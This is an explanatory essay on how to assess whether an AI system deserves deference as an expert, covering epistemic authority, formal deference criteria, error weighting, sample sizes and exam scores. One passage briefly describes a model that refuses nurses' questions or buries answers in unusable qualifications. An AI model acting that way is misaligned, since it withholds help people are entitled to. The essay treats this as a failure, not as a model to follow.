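# Measuring whether an AI system should count as an expert in a domain

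## What it means to defer to an AI system as an expert

An AI system counts as an expert in a domain, such as reading lung scans or forecasting floods, when its answers there are right far more often than most people's. To find out whether a system qualifies, assessors examine it, compare it with human specialists and record how its answers turn out. This work matters because people now take advice from AI systems on subjects they cannot judge for themselves. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that people often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for deeply specialised advice, so the models' reliability strongly affects people's choices. Relying on such advice also raises an older philosophical question about the grounds on which a person may accept someone else's word on a subject they do not understand.

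Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read CT scans of the lungs. For one patient, the system outputs a 90 percent probability that a small nodule is cancer. The radiologist studies the same scan and sees nothing alarming, and the system gives no reasoning for her to check. A biopsy would settle whether the nodule is cancer but carries risks, and waiting to see whether it grows might settle the question too late.

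Someone at the hospital has to decide beforehand what staff should do with such an answer. This is the overseer, the person or body responsible for deciding whether and how far people accept an AI system's judgments. To defer is to accept a judgment because of who or what made it, without checking the reasons oneself. The hospital defers if it orders the biopsy based on the system's output alone. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, grant that medical AI is often very accurate, but they argue that because it is opaque, relying on it undermines what doctors themselves know in high-stakes cases.

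In mathematics, by contrast, people can accept an AI system's proof without relying on the system's expertise if the proof is written in the formal language of a program called Lean. Lean's small core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. A system that fails 99 times in 100 can still produce one sound proof, and Lean will accept that one and reject the rest. People still have to rely on the kernel and confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

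No kernel exists for the lung scan, but the hospital can test the system on old scans for which it has since learned the answer. Assessors score each judgment against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, which here might be the biopsy result. Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 old scans, 100 of them from patients whose biopsies showed cancer. If the system flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 90 percent. If it clears 810 of the other 900, its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, is also 90 percent. But it has wrongly flagged the remaining 90, so half of the 180 patients it flagged do not have cancer. Even with a good record, then, the overseer must still decide whether that record is reason enough to accept an answer about the next scan that nobody can check.

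### Experts and authorities

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) sets out two versions of the best-known account of expertise, which comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In 2001 Goldman held that an expert's stock of true beliefs in a domain must reach "some non-comparative threshold". By 2018 he had specified that an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. Being the best-informed person in an ignorant village is therefore not enough. The account also applies to machines if we count answers instead of beliefs. An expert is then a person or system whose accuracy in a domain passes a high threshold and is well above that of most people.

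Someone or something is an epistemic authority (an authority in matters of knowledge) for a particular person if they are better placed than that person to answer questions in a domain. Jäger points out that most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children, though they know no more algebra than other adults do. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe even if she has little expertise in fish biology.

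Under Jäger's definition, an authority must be in a substantially better position than the other person in a given domain, at a given time, and with respect to a given aim, such as gaining true beliefs or understanding. "Substantially" excludes trivial gaps, so someone who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. The definition specifies a time because authority can lapse. A doctor who has always given sound advice but one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day stops being an authority for the patient. The other person must also correctly believe that the authority has this advantage, so a charlatan with a large following does not qualify. Finally, the authority must be "able, and prepared, to help" the other person reach their aim, and that ability must come from the authority's better position.

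Experts can fail Jäger's last condition. A specialist who will not talk to patients, or whom patients cannot understand, is an expert but not an authority for them. The condition needs some adjustment for software, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to be "prepared" to do anything. A workable reading is that the system's knowledge has to reach the user. If a model scores well on medical examinations but refuses to answer nurses' questions, or buries the answers in qualifications they cannot act on, it has not served as an authority for those nurses. An assessor who applies this condition will evaluate the answers that real users get when they ask in their own words.

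Authority in this relative sense does not automatically pass along a chain of reliance, because Jäger's definition requires the person relying on an authority to have a true belief about it. The scan-reading system may be an authority for the radiologist, and the radiologist for the patient, but the system is not an authority for the patient, who has never heard of it. A system can also be an authority for a rural clinic without a radiologist but not for a cancer centre with twenty, even if its error rate is the same in both places.

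Whether an AI system is an expert depends on whether it meets a threshold, but whether an overseer's staff should defer to it depends on the relation between the system and the staff. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, a paper on how laypeople recognise authoritative judgments, gives another reason to separate the two questions, which is that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A detective, for example, may treat a pathologist's opinion as one clue among several. Whether an authority's view should replace one's own reasons, rather than be weighed alongside them, is a separate dispute.

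### Whether accuracy is enough

Many philosophers deny that getting answers right, the only criterion discussed so far, is enough for expertise or authority. Their objection affects what an assessor should test.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two main kinds of account of what makes something an authority. On belief-based accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. On functional accounts, among which Lange counts that of the philosopher Rico Hauswald, it only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. A functionalist assessor would therefore only need to compare the system's error rates with those of the people who would otherwise decide. Lange sides with the functionalists, noting that some AI systems already do the work of human authorities and, in some areas, produce both fewer false alarms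 and fewer misses. Lange does not think their opacity disqualifies them, since laypeople cannot follow most specialists' reasoning either. Lange also argues that the belief requirement must be wrong because it seems so clear that AI systems already serve as authorities. This argument will persuade only people who share that intuition. Someone who thinks of a diagnostic model as an elaborate thermometer can agree that it is accurate and useful but see no reason to call it an authority.

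Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) take the opposing side in *Experts or Authorities?*. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the knower, and argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems do not have. IBME, the biomedical ethics institute of the University of Zurich, summarises their conclusion as allowing AI only a weak authority, and only in certain contexts. On their account, a hybrid of human and machine can become a full expert, and it forms when a person successfully makes the system part of their own thinking. It follows that an assessor should test, for example, a radiologist and their AI system as a single unit.

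That advice is sensible for any hospital where a doctor signs the report, but it helps less with the nodule, where the radiologist sees nothing and the system's output indicates cancer. If she follows the system whenever they disagree, the pair is only as accurate as the system alone, and it is hard to see what her understanding adds. If she sometimes overrules it, someone has to check whether doing so makes the pair more or less accurate.

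*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more sweeping objection. It argues that generative systems produce fluent answers without any of the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs, and that even when their answers are correct, they have no internal place where a claim could be "tested, withdrawn, or defended". An assessor persuaded by this objection would test whether the system drops a claim when shown good evidence against it and defends the claim when the evidence is bad. If assessors can run such a test, the question is partly empirical, and the paper's premise looks less secure for systems that run code to check their own results and discard drafts that fail. A defender of this view could reply that such behavior is only more output, but then no test result could count for or against the view, and an overseer could do little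 with it.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the overseer wants. Jäger treats authority as relative to an aim, and describes understanding as grasping how the elements of a complex whole are systematically connected, which typically includes weighing the reasons for and against a thesis. An accurate probability given without explanation is very useful to a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy, but of little use to a medical student who wants to understand lung disease. An assessor should therefore examine the system's accuracy for the patient's purpose, and its explanations and what students learn from them for the student's.

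Understanding can matter in cases nobody has tested. A radiologist who knows why a certain shadow indicates cancer might notice that this patient's shadow has another cause, such as an old surgical scar. A system that has learned only that such shadows correlate with cancer may be unable to. Even a strict functionalist, who judges expertise by performance alone, therefore has a reason to care about understanding, because it is a clue to whether a system will stay accurate in new cases. The clue is fallible, since people with excellent explanations are often wrong too. Direct tests on unusual cases are better evidence where an assessor can get them.

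Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the argument that because patients trust surgeons whose reasoning they cannot follow, they should extend the same trust to equally opaque AI systems. Human experts and AI systems may both be opaque to some degree, but Boisseau denies that this makes both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to presenting AI systems as capable of "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". If Boisseau is right, an assessor cannot use people's confidence in the medical profession as a reason to trust an AI system, and has to collect evidence about the system itself.

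Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy. Its defenders use it to argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which is a weaker claim than that AI is an expert. Majszak and Sartori add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other, and that AI may be a new kind of case that falls under both. Duede, in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, draws a different lesson from AI's mixed character: belief in an instrument's reliability is justified differently from belief in an expert's, and belief in the reliability of deep learning (the training method behind most current AI) reduces to neither.

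Majszak and Sartori seem right on the narrow point, since authority without expertise is common, as the grandmother example shows. But Boisseau's warning still holds despite their reply. Surgeons, machines and fortune-tellers are all opaque, and opacity alone gives no reason to trust any of them. Surgeons earn trust through training, examination, supervised practice and the threat of losing their licence. The analogy supports deferring to a machine only if the machine has some counterpart to these.

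Under another proposal, from *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people may legitimately grant a technology authority for a task when they understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. An assessor would then need to examine the users as well as the system. For example, a radiologist who does not know that a system was not trained on children's scans could not legitimately defer to it when reading one.

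### A formal criterion

Philosophers who work with probability have tried to define deference precisely, and their definition applies whether or not the source has beliefs. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "expert" for anything that deserves deference in forming opinions, including a body of evidence or the objective chances of an event.

The traditional rule, Reflection, has the overseer match the source exactly. On learning that the source's probability for some claim *q* is *t*, the overseer adopts *t* as well:

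π(*q* | P(*q*) = *t*) = *t*

Here π stands for the overseer's probabilities, P for the source's, whatever they turn out to be, and the vertical bar means "given that". As a rule for every question at once, Reflection fails when the source is unsure whether it is the best judge available. For example, a source might be only 70 percent confident that it is. Supposing that it is the best judge, Reflection requires the overseer to adopt its opinions, including the 70 percent. But on that supposition the overseer must be 100 percent confident that the source is the best judge. An overseer who followed Reflection could therefore never defer to a source that might have doubts about itself.

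Under one popular repair of the deference rule, the overseer adopts the opinions the source would hold after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired rule is far too permissive. In one of their examples, the source always puts 80 percent probability on whichever of two possibilities is false, and an overseer can know this and still satisfy the rule.

Their own proposal starts from decisions. To defer to a source is to prefer, for every decision, to have someone choose by the source's probabilities instead of one's own prior ones, meaning the probabilities one holds before hearing from the source. The overseer's own goals stay fixed throughout, so the proposal covers handing over an estimate of the odds and does not cover handing a decision to a system with aims of its own. Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they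 call total trust. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

Eπ(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

where Eπ is the overseer's estimate and E the source's. In words: on learning that the source's estimate is at least *t*, the overseer's estimate becomes at least *t* too. The overseer moves to the same side of the line as the source without having to land on the same number.

Nobody defers to a weather forecaster about everything, and the local form of total trust restricts the condition to quantities that belong to one question, such as tomorrow's rain. It then has to hold in both directions, for estimates at or above a threshold and for estimates at or below it. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives an example. A forecaster only ever announces one of four probabilities of rain, and the overseer knows her habits:

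| Her probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often rain follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | always |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% of the time |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% of the time |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | never |

Before hearing from her, the overseer puts the chance of rain at 40 percent, the average over all days. She is slightly overconfident when she says 75 percent, so the overseer's best estimate on those days is 70 percent, and reflection fails. Total trust still holds. If the overseer learns only that her figure is 75 percent or higher, the average also includes the days when she says 100 percent, when she is always right, and this raises the estimate to exactly 75 percent. The condition is also met at the other thresholds.

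Suppose the overseer can take a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Deciding alone at 40 percent, the overseer declines and gets nothing. If the forecaster decides, she accepts on the 40 percent of days when her figure is 75 or 100, it rains on three quarters of those days, and the average gain is $2 a day. Delegating beats deciding alone whatever the stakes, even on a bet that exploits her overconfidence. For instance, a bet that wins $28 and loses $72 is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72 percent. She will wrongly accept it on days when she says 75 percent, but her gains on days when she says 100 percent outweigh those losses, and delegating still earns $1.20 a day on average. An overseer who knows she is overconfident can do better still by hearing her forecast, correcting 75 percent to 70 and then choosing, which earns about $1.87 a day on the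 second bet.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts a source's estimate of a quantity if and only if they expect it to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable in this sense if anyone trying to score well on it does best by giving their honest estimate. An overseer may be wrong to delegate to a source even if they expect it to do better on one reasonable measure, such as the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome).

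A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows how a source can have a better average score than its overseer and still make worse decisions. Suppose a source gives a claim a 90 percent probability half of the time, and the claim is then true in 80 percent of cases. The other half of the time it gives 40 percent, and the claim is always false. The source has an expected squared error of 0.165, compared with 0.24 for an overseer who always says 40 percent. But if a bet is worth taking only above 85 percent, the source will accept it whenever it gives 90 percent, and an overseer who delegates the decision will lose money on average. An overseer deciding alone would decline the bet and lose nothing. Unlike the rain forecaster, this source has no answers that are both certain and correct to offset its overconfidence. Beating its users on a single average score is therefore not enough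 for an AI system to meet the criterion, especially when the decision depends on very high or very low probabilities.

For the rain bet, arithmetic confirms that total trust and willingness to delegate go together. For limited questions in general, Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone who would delegate every decision on a question to a source totally trusts the source about it. An overseer would most like to use the converse, that anyone who totally trusts a source about a question would delegate every decision on it to that source, but Dorst and colleagues only conjectured this.

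Total trust is a formal concept related to authority, but it does not establish expertise in Goldman's sense, because it compares the source with one particular overseer and requires no minimum gap between them. Someone with no information about a yes-or-no question could totally trust a source that is right 55 percent of the time, as long as it claims no more than 55 percent confidence. A specialist who already knows everything the source knows would gain nothing by handing over the decision. Total trust also depends on what the overseer expects, and an overseer can expect accuracy from a bad source. The hospital can use its thousand old scans to check whether that expectation is justified for similar scans and for staff like its own.

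## Stating which expertise is claimed, and against whom

The hospital can use its thousand old scans to test a claim only if the claim is specific enough to be false. "Expert in radiology" is too vague. Radiologists read mammograms, look for fractures and measure tumours, and the phrase doesn't specify which of these jobs the system does well or whom it outperforms. An assessor therefore begins by rewriting the claim to specify a task, a population of cases, a comparator (the person, group or existing practice to measure the system against), how serious each kind of error is, and how confident the overseer must be in the result before acting on it.

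The rewritten claim for the lung-scan system might read: "Among adults whose CT scan at this hospital shows a small nodule, the system's recommendations for or against biopsy cause less total harm than those of the hospital's chest radiologists, counting one missed cancer as being as harmful as 20 false alarms. The evidence supports this with 95 percent confidence." A poor result on the old scans would now count against the claim. The claim also doesn't cover children, other hospitals or other kinds of scan. Regulators ask manufacturers of medical devices for a similar statement, called the "intended use".

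### Whether anyone can be an expert in the domain

If nobody can do a task well, no claim of expertise in it can be true. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuitions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens later. The person also needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

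Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about specific incidents identified a range of cues, including some that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock-picking fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting also fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that highly educated and experienced experts made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer from the consistency of this failure that the task is impossible.

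That inference is less secure when the candidate is a machine. People may consistently fail because there are no cues or because the cues are too weak for them to notice and apply reliably. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with those of statistical formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days.

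The formulas were still often wrong. In such a domain, a system could outperform every human and still fall short of the high accuracy required of an expert. An overseer might reasonably prefer its answers to anyone else's, but should treat them as guesses. An assessor can find out whether a domain has usable cues by checking whether any method, human or mechanical, has beaten a forecast that always predicts the average outcome.

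Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A hospital could make a milder version of this mistake by biopsying only the nodules its AI system flags. Cancers the system missed would then stay out of the records for months or years, making the system's sensitivity look higher than it was.

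### Uneven skill within a domain

Even where expertise is possible, it rarely covers a whole profession. The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which occupations develop expertise. Livestock judges and test pilots did well, and stockbrokers and court judges did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors had mixed results because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be reliable at assessing unpaid invoices but much less reliable at recognizing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the normal case.

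AI systems can be at least as uneven. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, perform in the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human help in 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs (the long computations that produce a model) for problems, and in 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

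No single figure can describe such a system's skill at "AI research", because the average depends on what people ask it to do. The agents would succeed about 74 percent of the time if nine in ten tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, but only about 30 percent of the time if those proportions were reversed. This also makes trends hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, but cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Some or all of the rise may therefore come from people learning which tasks to give the agents.

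These figures may not cover some parts of research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the study criticised the agents' research judgment. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended research problems. An overseer who accepts an agent's warnings about a training run therefore still has little reason to accept its opinion on which experiment to run next. Even the 79 percent does not establish expertise in monitoring, because it is reported without a human success rate on the same tasks.

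### Choosing the comparator

When deciding whether to defer to a system, the natural comparison is with whoever or whatever would handle the cases without it. For the rural clinic without a radiologist, that may be no reading at all, and for the cancer centre it is the centre's own specialists. For most hospitals, which fall between the two, it is current practice, including tired night-shift readers, delays, second opinions and any software already in use. A test in which rested specialists read scans in a quiet room can make current practice look better than it is.

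A manufacturer selling to hundreds of hospitals may prefer to compare its system with the median practitioner. A system that beats the median could still reduce accuracy at a hospital whose radiologists are better than that. The most demanding comparison is with the best available panel, in which several leading specialists discuss each case together. This comparison suits an overseer who wants to let the system overrule individual specialists. But if the panel's verdicts also serve as the reference standard, the system cannot outperform the panel, because every disagreement counts as the system's error.

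An expert can be compared with a statistical formula as well as with other people. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers in Klein's tradition measure professionals against their most successful peers, while those in Kahneman's measure them against the best possible statistical use of the same information. An experienced clinician can match the best of their peers and still fall short of the statistical standard. In one study, 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg then built a simple formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same policy without day-to-day variation. A complex AI system might therefore beat a specialist just by being more consistent, so an assessor should check whether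 a simple formula does as well as the system.

An overseer must also decide what counts as success against the comparator. A faster or cheaper system might be acceptable even if it performs slightly worse. In that case, the overseer sets the largest acceptable shortfall, called the non-inferiority margin, before the test.

Another approach is to rank the system among people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed this to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The levels also apply to specialised systems. For example, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025)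 notes that the scheme classes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a virtuoso in its narrow domain.

The meaning of a percentile depends on who else is in the ranking. Morris and colleagues ranked systems among skilled adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, giving both the same tasks, instructions and tools. That sample suits their purpose, which is to measure general abilities such as memory and reasoning. But a first-year radiology trainee, who is not yet an expert, would probably rank above its 90th percentile at reading lung scans. Burnell and colleagues warn that their tests cannot replace an evaluation of the system in the work it will do.

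A rank also doesn't show how good the performance is. If 1,000 people pick stocks at random, about 100 will finish the year at or above the 90th percentile. In a profession where almost everyone is excellent, a system at the 40th percentile might deserve deference. The percentile definition remains useful as an early attempt to give "expert" a measurable meaning, but an overseer needs to know how much harm the system's errors would do.

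### Weighing the errors

A diagnostician can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and a system may be better than a specialist in one respect and worse in the other. Suppose the specialist has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, while the AI system has 92 and 82. To compare them, the overseer puts a cost on each error, here 20 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm. The expected loss per 1,000 patients is then

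1,000 × [20 × *p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

where *p* is the prevalence, the share of patients who have cancer.

If the prevalence is 5 percent, 50 of the 1,000 patients have cancer. The specialist misses 7.5 of them on average, which adds 150 to the loss, and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, for a total loss of 245. The AI system misses only 4, which adds 80, but wrongly flags 171, for a total of 251, so the specialist is slightly better. At a prevalence of 10 percent, the specialist has 15 misses and 90 false alarms, while the AI system has 8 misses and 162 false alarms, so the AI system is clearly better. The table adds a rarer disease and the option of reading no scans, for which the loss is 20 per cancer.

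| Prevalence | Loss with specialist | Loss with AI system | Loss with no service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 114.5 | 187.1 | 100 |
| 5% | 245 | 251 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 390 | 322 | 2,000 |

The specialist and the AI system would serve the hospital equally well at a cancer prevalence of about 5.4 percent. In the hospital's collection of old scans, one patient in ten had cancer, so a test on that collection would favour the AI system. If only one in twenty future patients has cancer, the hospital would do slightly better with the specialist, even if neither one's sensitivity or specificity changed. Both measures may change too, because a population with less cancer may have smaller tumours or more scars that resemble them.

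The comparator matters just as much. At 5 percent prevalence, the AI system does slightly worse than the specialist, but it reduces the loss by about three quarters in a clinic that would otherwise read no scans. At 0.5 percent, both the system and the specialist do more harm than reading no scans, because the harm from false alarms among healthy people outweighs the benefit of finding the few cancers.

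The specialist makes fewer errors than the AI system at both 5 and 10 percent prevalence (105 against 170 at 10 percent), so the specialist would rank higher on accuracy alone even where the AI system does less harm.

How much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a value judgment, and a small change in it can reverse the result. At 5 percent prevalence, counting a miss as 22 false alarms instead of 20 puts the AI system ahead, with a weighted error total of 259 against 260. The overseer should therefore set this ratio before seeing any results, perhaps by asking how many patients it would be right to send for a needless biopsy to avoid missing one cancer. Where people disagree, the assessor can report the break-even point. At 5 percent prevalence, the AI system is better for anyone who thinks a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10 percent, the ratio only has to be above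 about 10.

### How many cases the claim requires

A difference of 6 between the specialist's loss and the AI system's should not persuade anyone by itself. At 5 percent prevalence, one percentage point of sensitivity changes the loss by 10, and a test with a few dozen cancers cannot measure sensitivity that precisely. The amount of evidence the overseer needs depends on the required confidence, and is easiest to calculate when a system has made no errors.

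If a system's true error rate is *p*, and the test cases are independent of one another, the probability that it gets all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the error rate at which such a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

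*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent, because a system with a higher rate would get all 100 right less than one time in twenty. After 1,000 such cases, the bound is 0.3 percent.

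Only cases in which the error could have happened count towards *n*. A system cannot miss a cancer in a healthy patient, so to show that it misses fewer than 1 percent of cancers, the hospital needs about 300 patients with cancer and no misses. At a prevalence of 5 percent, it would have to follow about 6,000 patients to find them. The cases may also be less independent than they seem. Ten images of the same tumour are closer to one case than to ten, and no number of scans from one manufacturer's scanner will reveal a flaw that appears only with another's. If the developer updates the system, the perfect record applies only to the old version.

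Showing that a grave error is sufficiently rare can take a very large number of test cases. Suppose a system recommends drug doses, and its overseer will tolerate a fatal recommendation at most once in 100,000 prescriptions. Under the rule of three, the system must complete 300,000 independent prescriptions without a fatal error to show that it meets this limit. A hospital that checked 50 a day would need more than 16 years. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the requirement to roughly 474,000 prescriptions. Even a system whose true error rate is a third of the permitted maximum has only a 37 percent chance of completing all 300,000 without a fatal error.

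The overseer can make the requirement manageable by relying less on the system. For example, the hospital could add a separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. If that program stops 99 of every 100 fatal recommendations, the AI system can make one fatal recommendation per 1,000 prescriptions and still meet the overall target, and 3,000 error-free cases would be enough to support the claim that its rate is that low. The hospital would also have to test the blocking program, including on the kinds of prescription the AI system gets wrong.

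## Examinations and benchmark scores as qualifying evidence

An overseer can look up a system's exam results in minutes, whereas following thousands of patients takes years. Developers report scores on professional exams and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. One widely used medical benchmark, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions drawn from the US medical licensing exam. Most describe a patient and offer four possible answers. Before treating a score as evidence of expertise, an assessor needs to know where the pass mark comes from and whether a system could reach it without the expertise.

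### Marks relative to other candidates

Some exams pass candidates according to how they compare with the other candidates. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, gives the example of a pass mark one standard deviation below the group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of candidates pass, however capable the group is that year. A proposal to license medical AI at the median score on US licensing exams would also set a relative mark.

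The best-known dispute over such a ranking concerns the now-obsolete GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the company announced that it had scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated the percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure roughly matched a score chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower than other candidates.

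Martínez then ranked the same score, 298 out of 400, against other groups. Martínez used official averages to estimate the spread of scores among first-time candidates and among those who passed, assuming a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
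| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th (the paper gives both) | 69th | 15th |

Only the last row compares GPT-4 with people qualified to practise. Among them, it scored about average overall and poorly on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how OpenAI's collaborators had graded the essays, so the 15th-percentile essay result is uncertain.

### Marks fixed by content

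The pass mark for most licensing exams is instead based on what a candidate ought to know. A common way to set it is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006) explains the usual procedure. Each judge imagines 100 candidates who are only just competent and estimates how many would answer each question correctly. The board averages the judges' estimates for each question and adds up the averages. The sum is the cut score, and candidates who reach it pass.

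Suppose three judges assess a five-question exam:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **3.40** | **2.90** | **3.75** | **3.35** |

The cut score is 3.35, or 67 percent, so a candidate needs four correct answers. If Judge B alone had set the cut score, three would have been enough.

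Boards often reduce such disagreement by showing judges each other's estimates and asking them to try again. In Cizek's example, with 13 judges and 10 questions, the judges' averages ranged from 57 percent (the most lenient) to 82 percent (the strictest) in the first round, and from 63 to 79 percent in the second. Ricker points out that the final estimates may no longer express what each judge thinks. Exam boards have continued to use the overall method, even though a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called it "fundamentally flawed" and expressed doubt that judges can keep a borderline candidate in mind at all.

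A pass shows that a candidate did at least as well on these questions as the judges expected of someone barely competent. With only five questions, it is weak evidence that the candidate is even barely competent. If the judges' estimates are right and the questions are independent, a barely competent candidate would get the four correct answers needed to pass, or more, only 46 percent of the time. A weaker candidate, with a 50 percent chance on every question, would pass 19 percent of the time. On a 100-question exam with the same 67 percent mark, the weaker candidate would pass less than one time in 2,000.

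A longer exam still sets only a minimum standard. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 language models on four medical benchmarks and compared their scores with published human scores. On MedQA, the human pass mark is 60 percent and the expert score is 87 percent. All 14 models passed, including one that scored 67 percent, but only 10 exceeded the expert score.

### Whether a "barely competent human" is the right standard

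Angoff's judges imagine a human being, in whom knowledge and skill usually develop together. A trainee who can name the treatment for a rare metabolic disease has almost certainly also learned to notice when a patient is getting worse, so an exam board can leave many basic skills like this untested. A language model may have read about the rare disease without learning to notice when a patient is getting worse.

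*MediQAl*, a study using French medical questions, found that models were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate on questions requiring several steps of reasoning than on questions about facts or understanding. People may also find reasoning questions harder, so this gap alone does not make the models unusual. But the gap varied widely between models. On questions without answer options, it was about 14 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8 for o3, a later model trained to reason. Two systems with the same total score can therefore have quite different abilities, and judges who picture a typical human trainee cannot allow for this.

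The cut score still works as a minimum number of correct answers, but assessors cannot infer from a pass that an AI system has the skills the exam left out, so they have to test those separately. They could also borrow from a method that the measurement researcher Richard Jaeger proposed in 1982, in which judges decide whether every candidate should be able to answer a question, so they do not have to imagine a borderline human. A hospital could use the same criterion to pick out essential questions, such as recognising a lethal dose, and reject any system that misses one, whatever its total score.

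### Questions the system has already seen

A benchmark score is weak evidence of expertise if the model learned from text containing the benchmark's questions or close copies of them, a problem called training-data contamination. Because benchmarks are public and many websites copy them, this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. The model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out, in which case its score will overstate how well it would do on new cases, such as a new patient.

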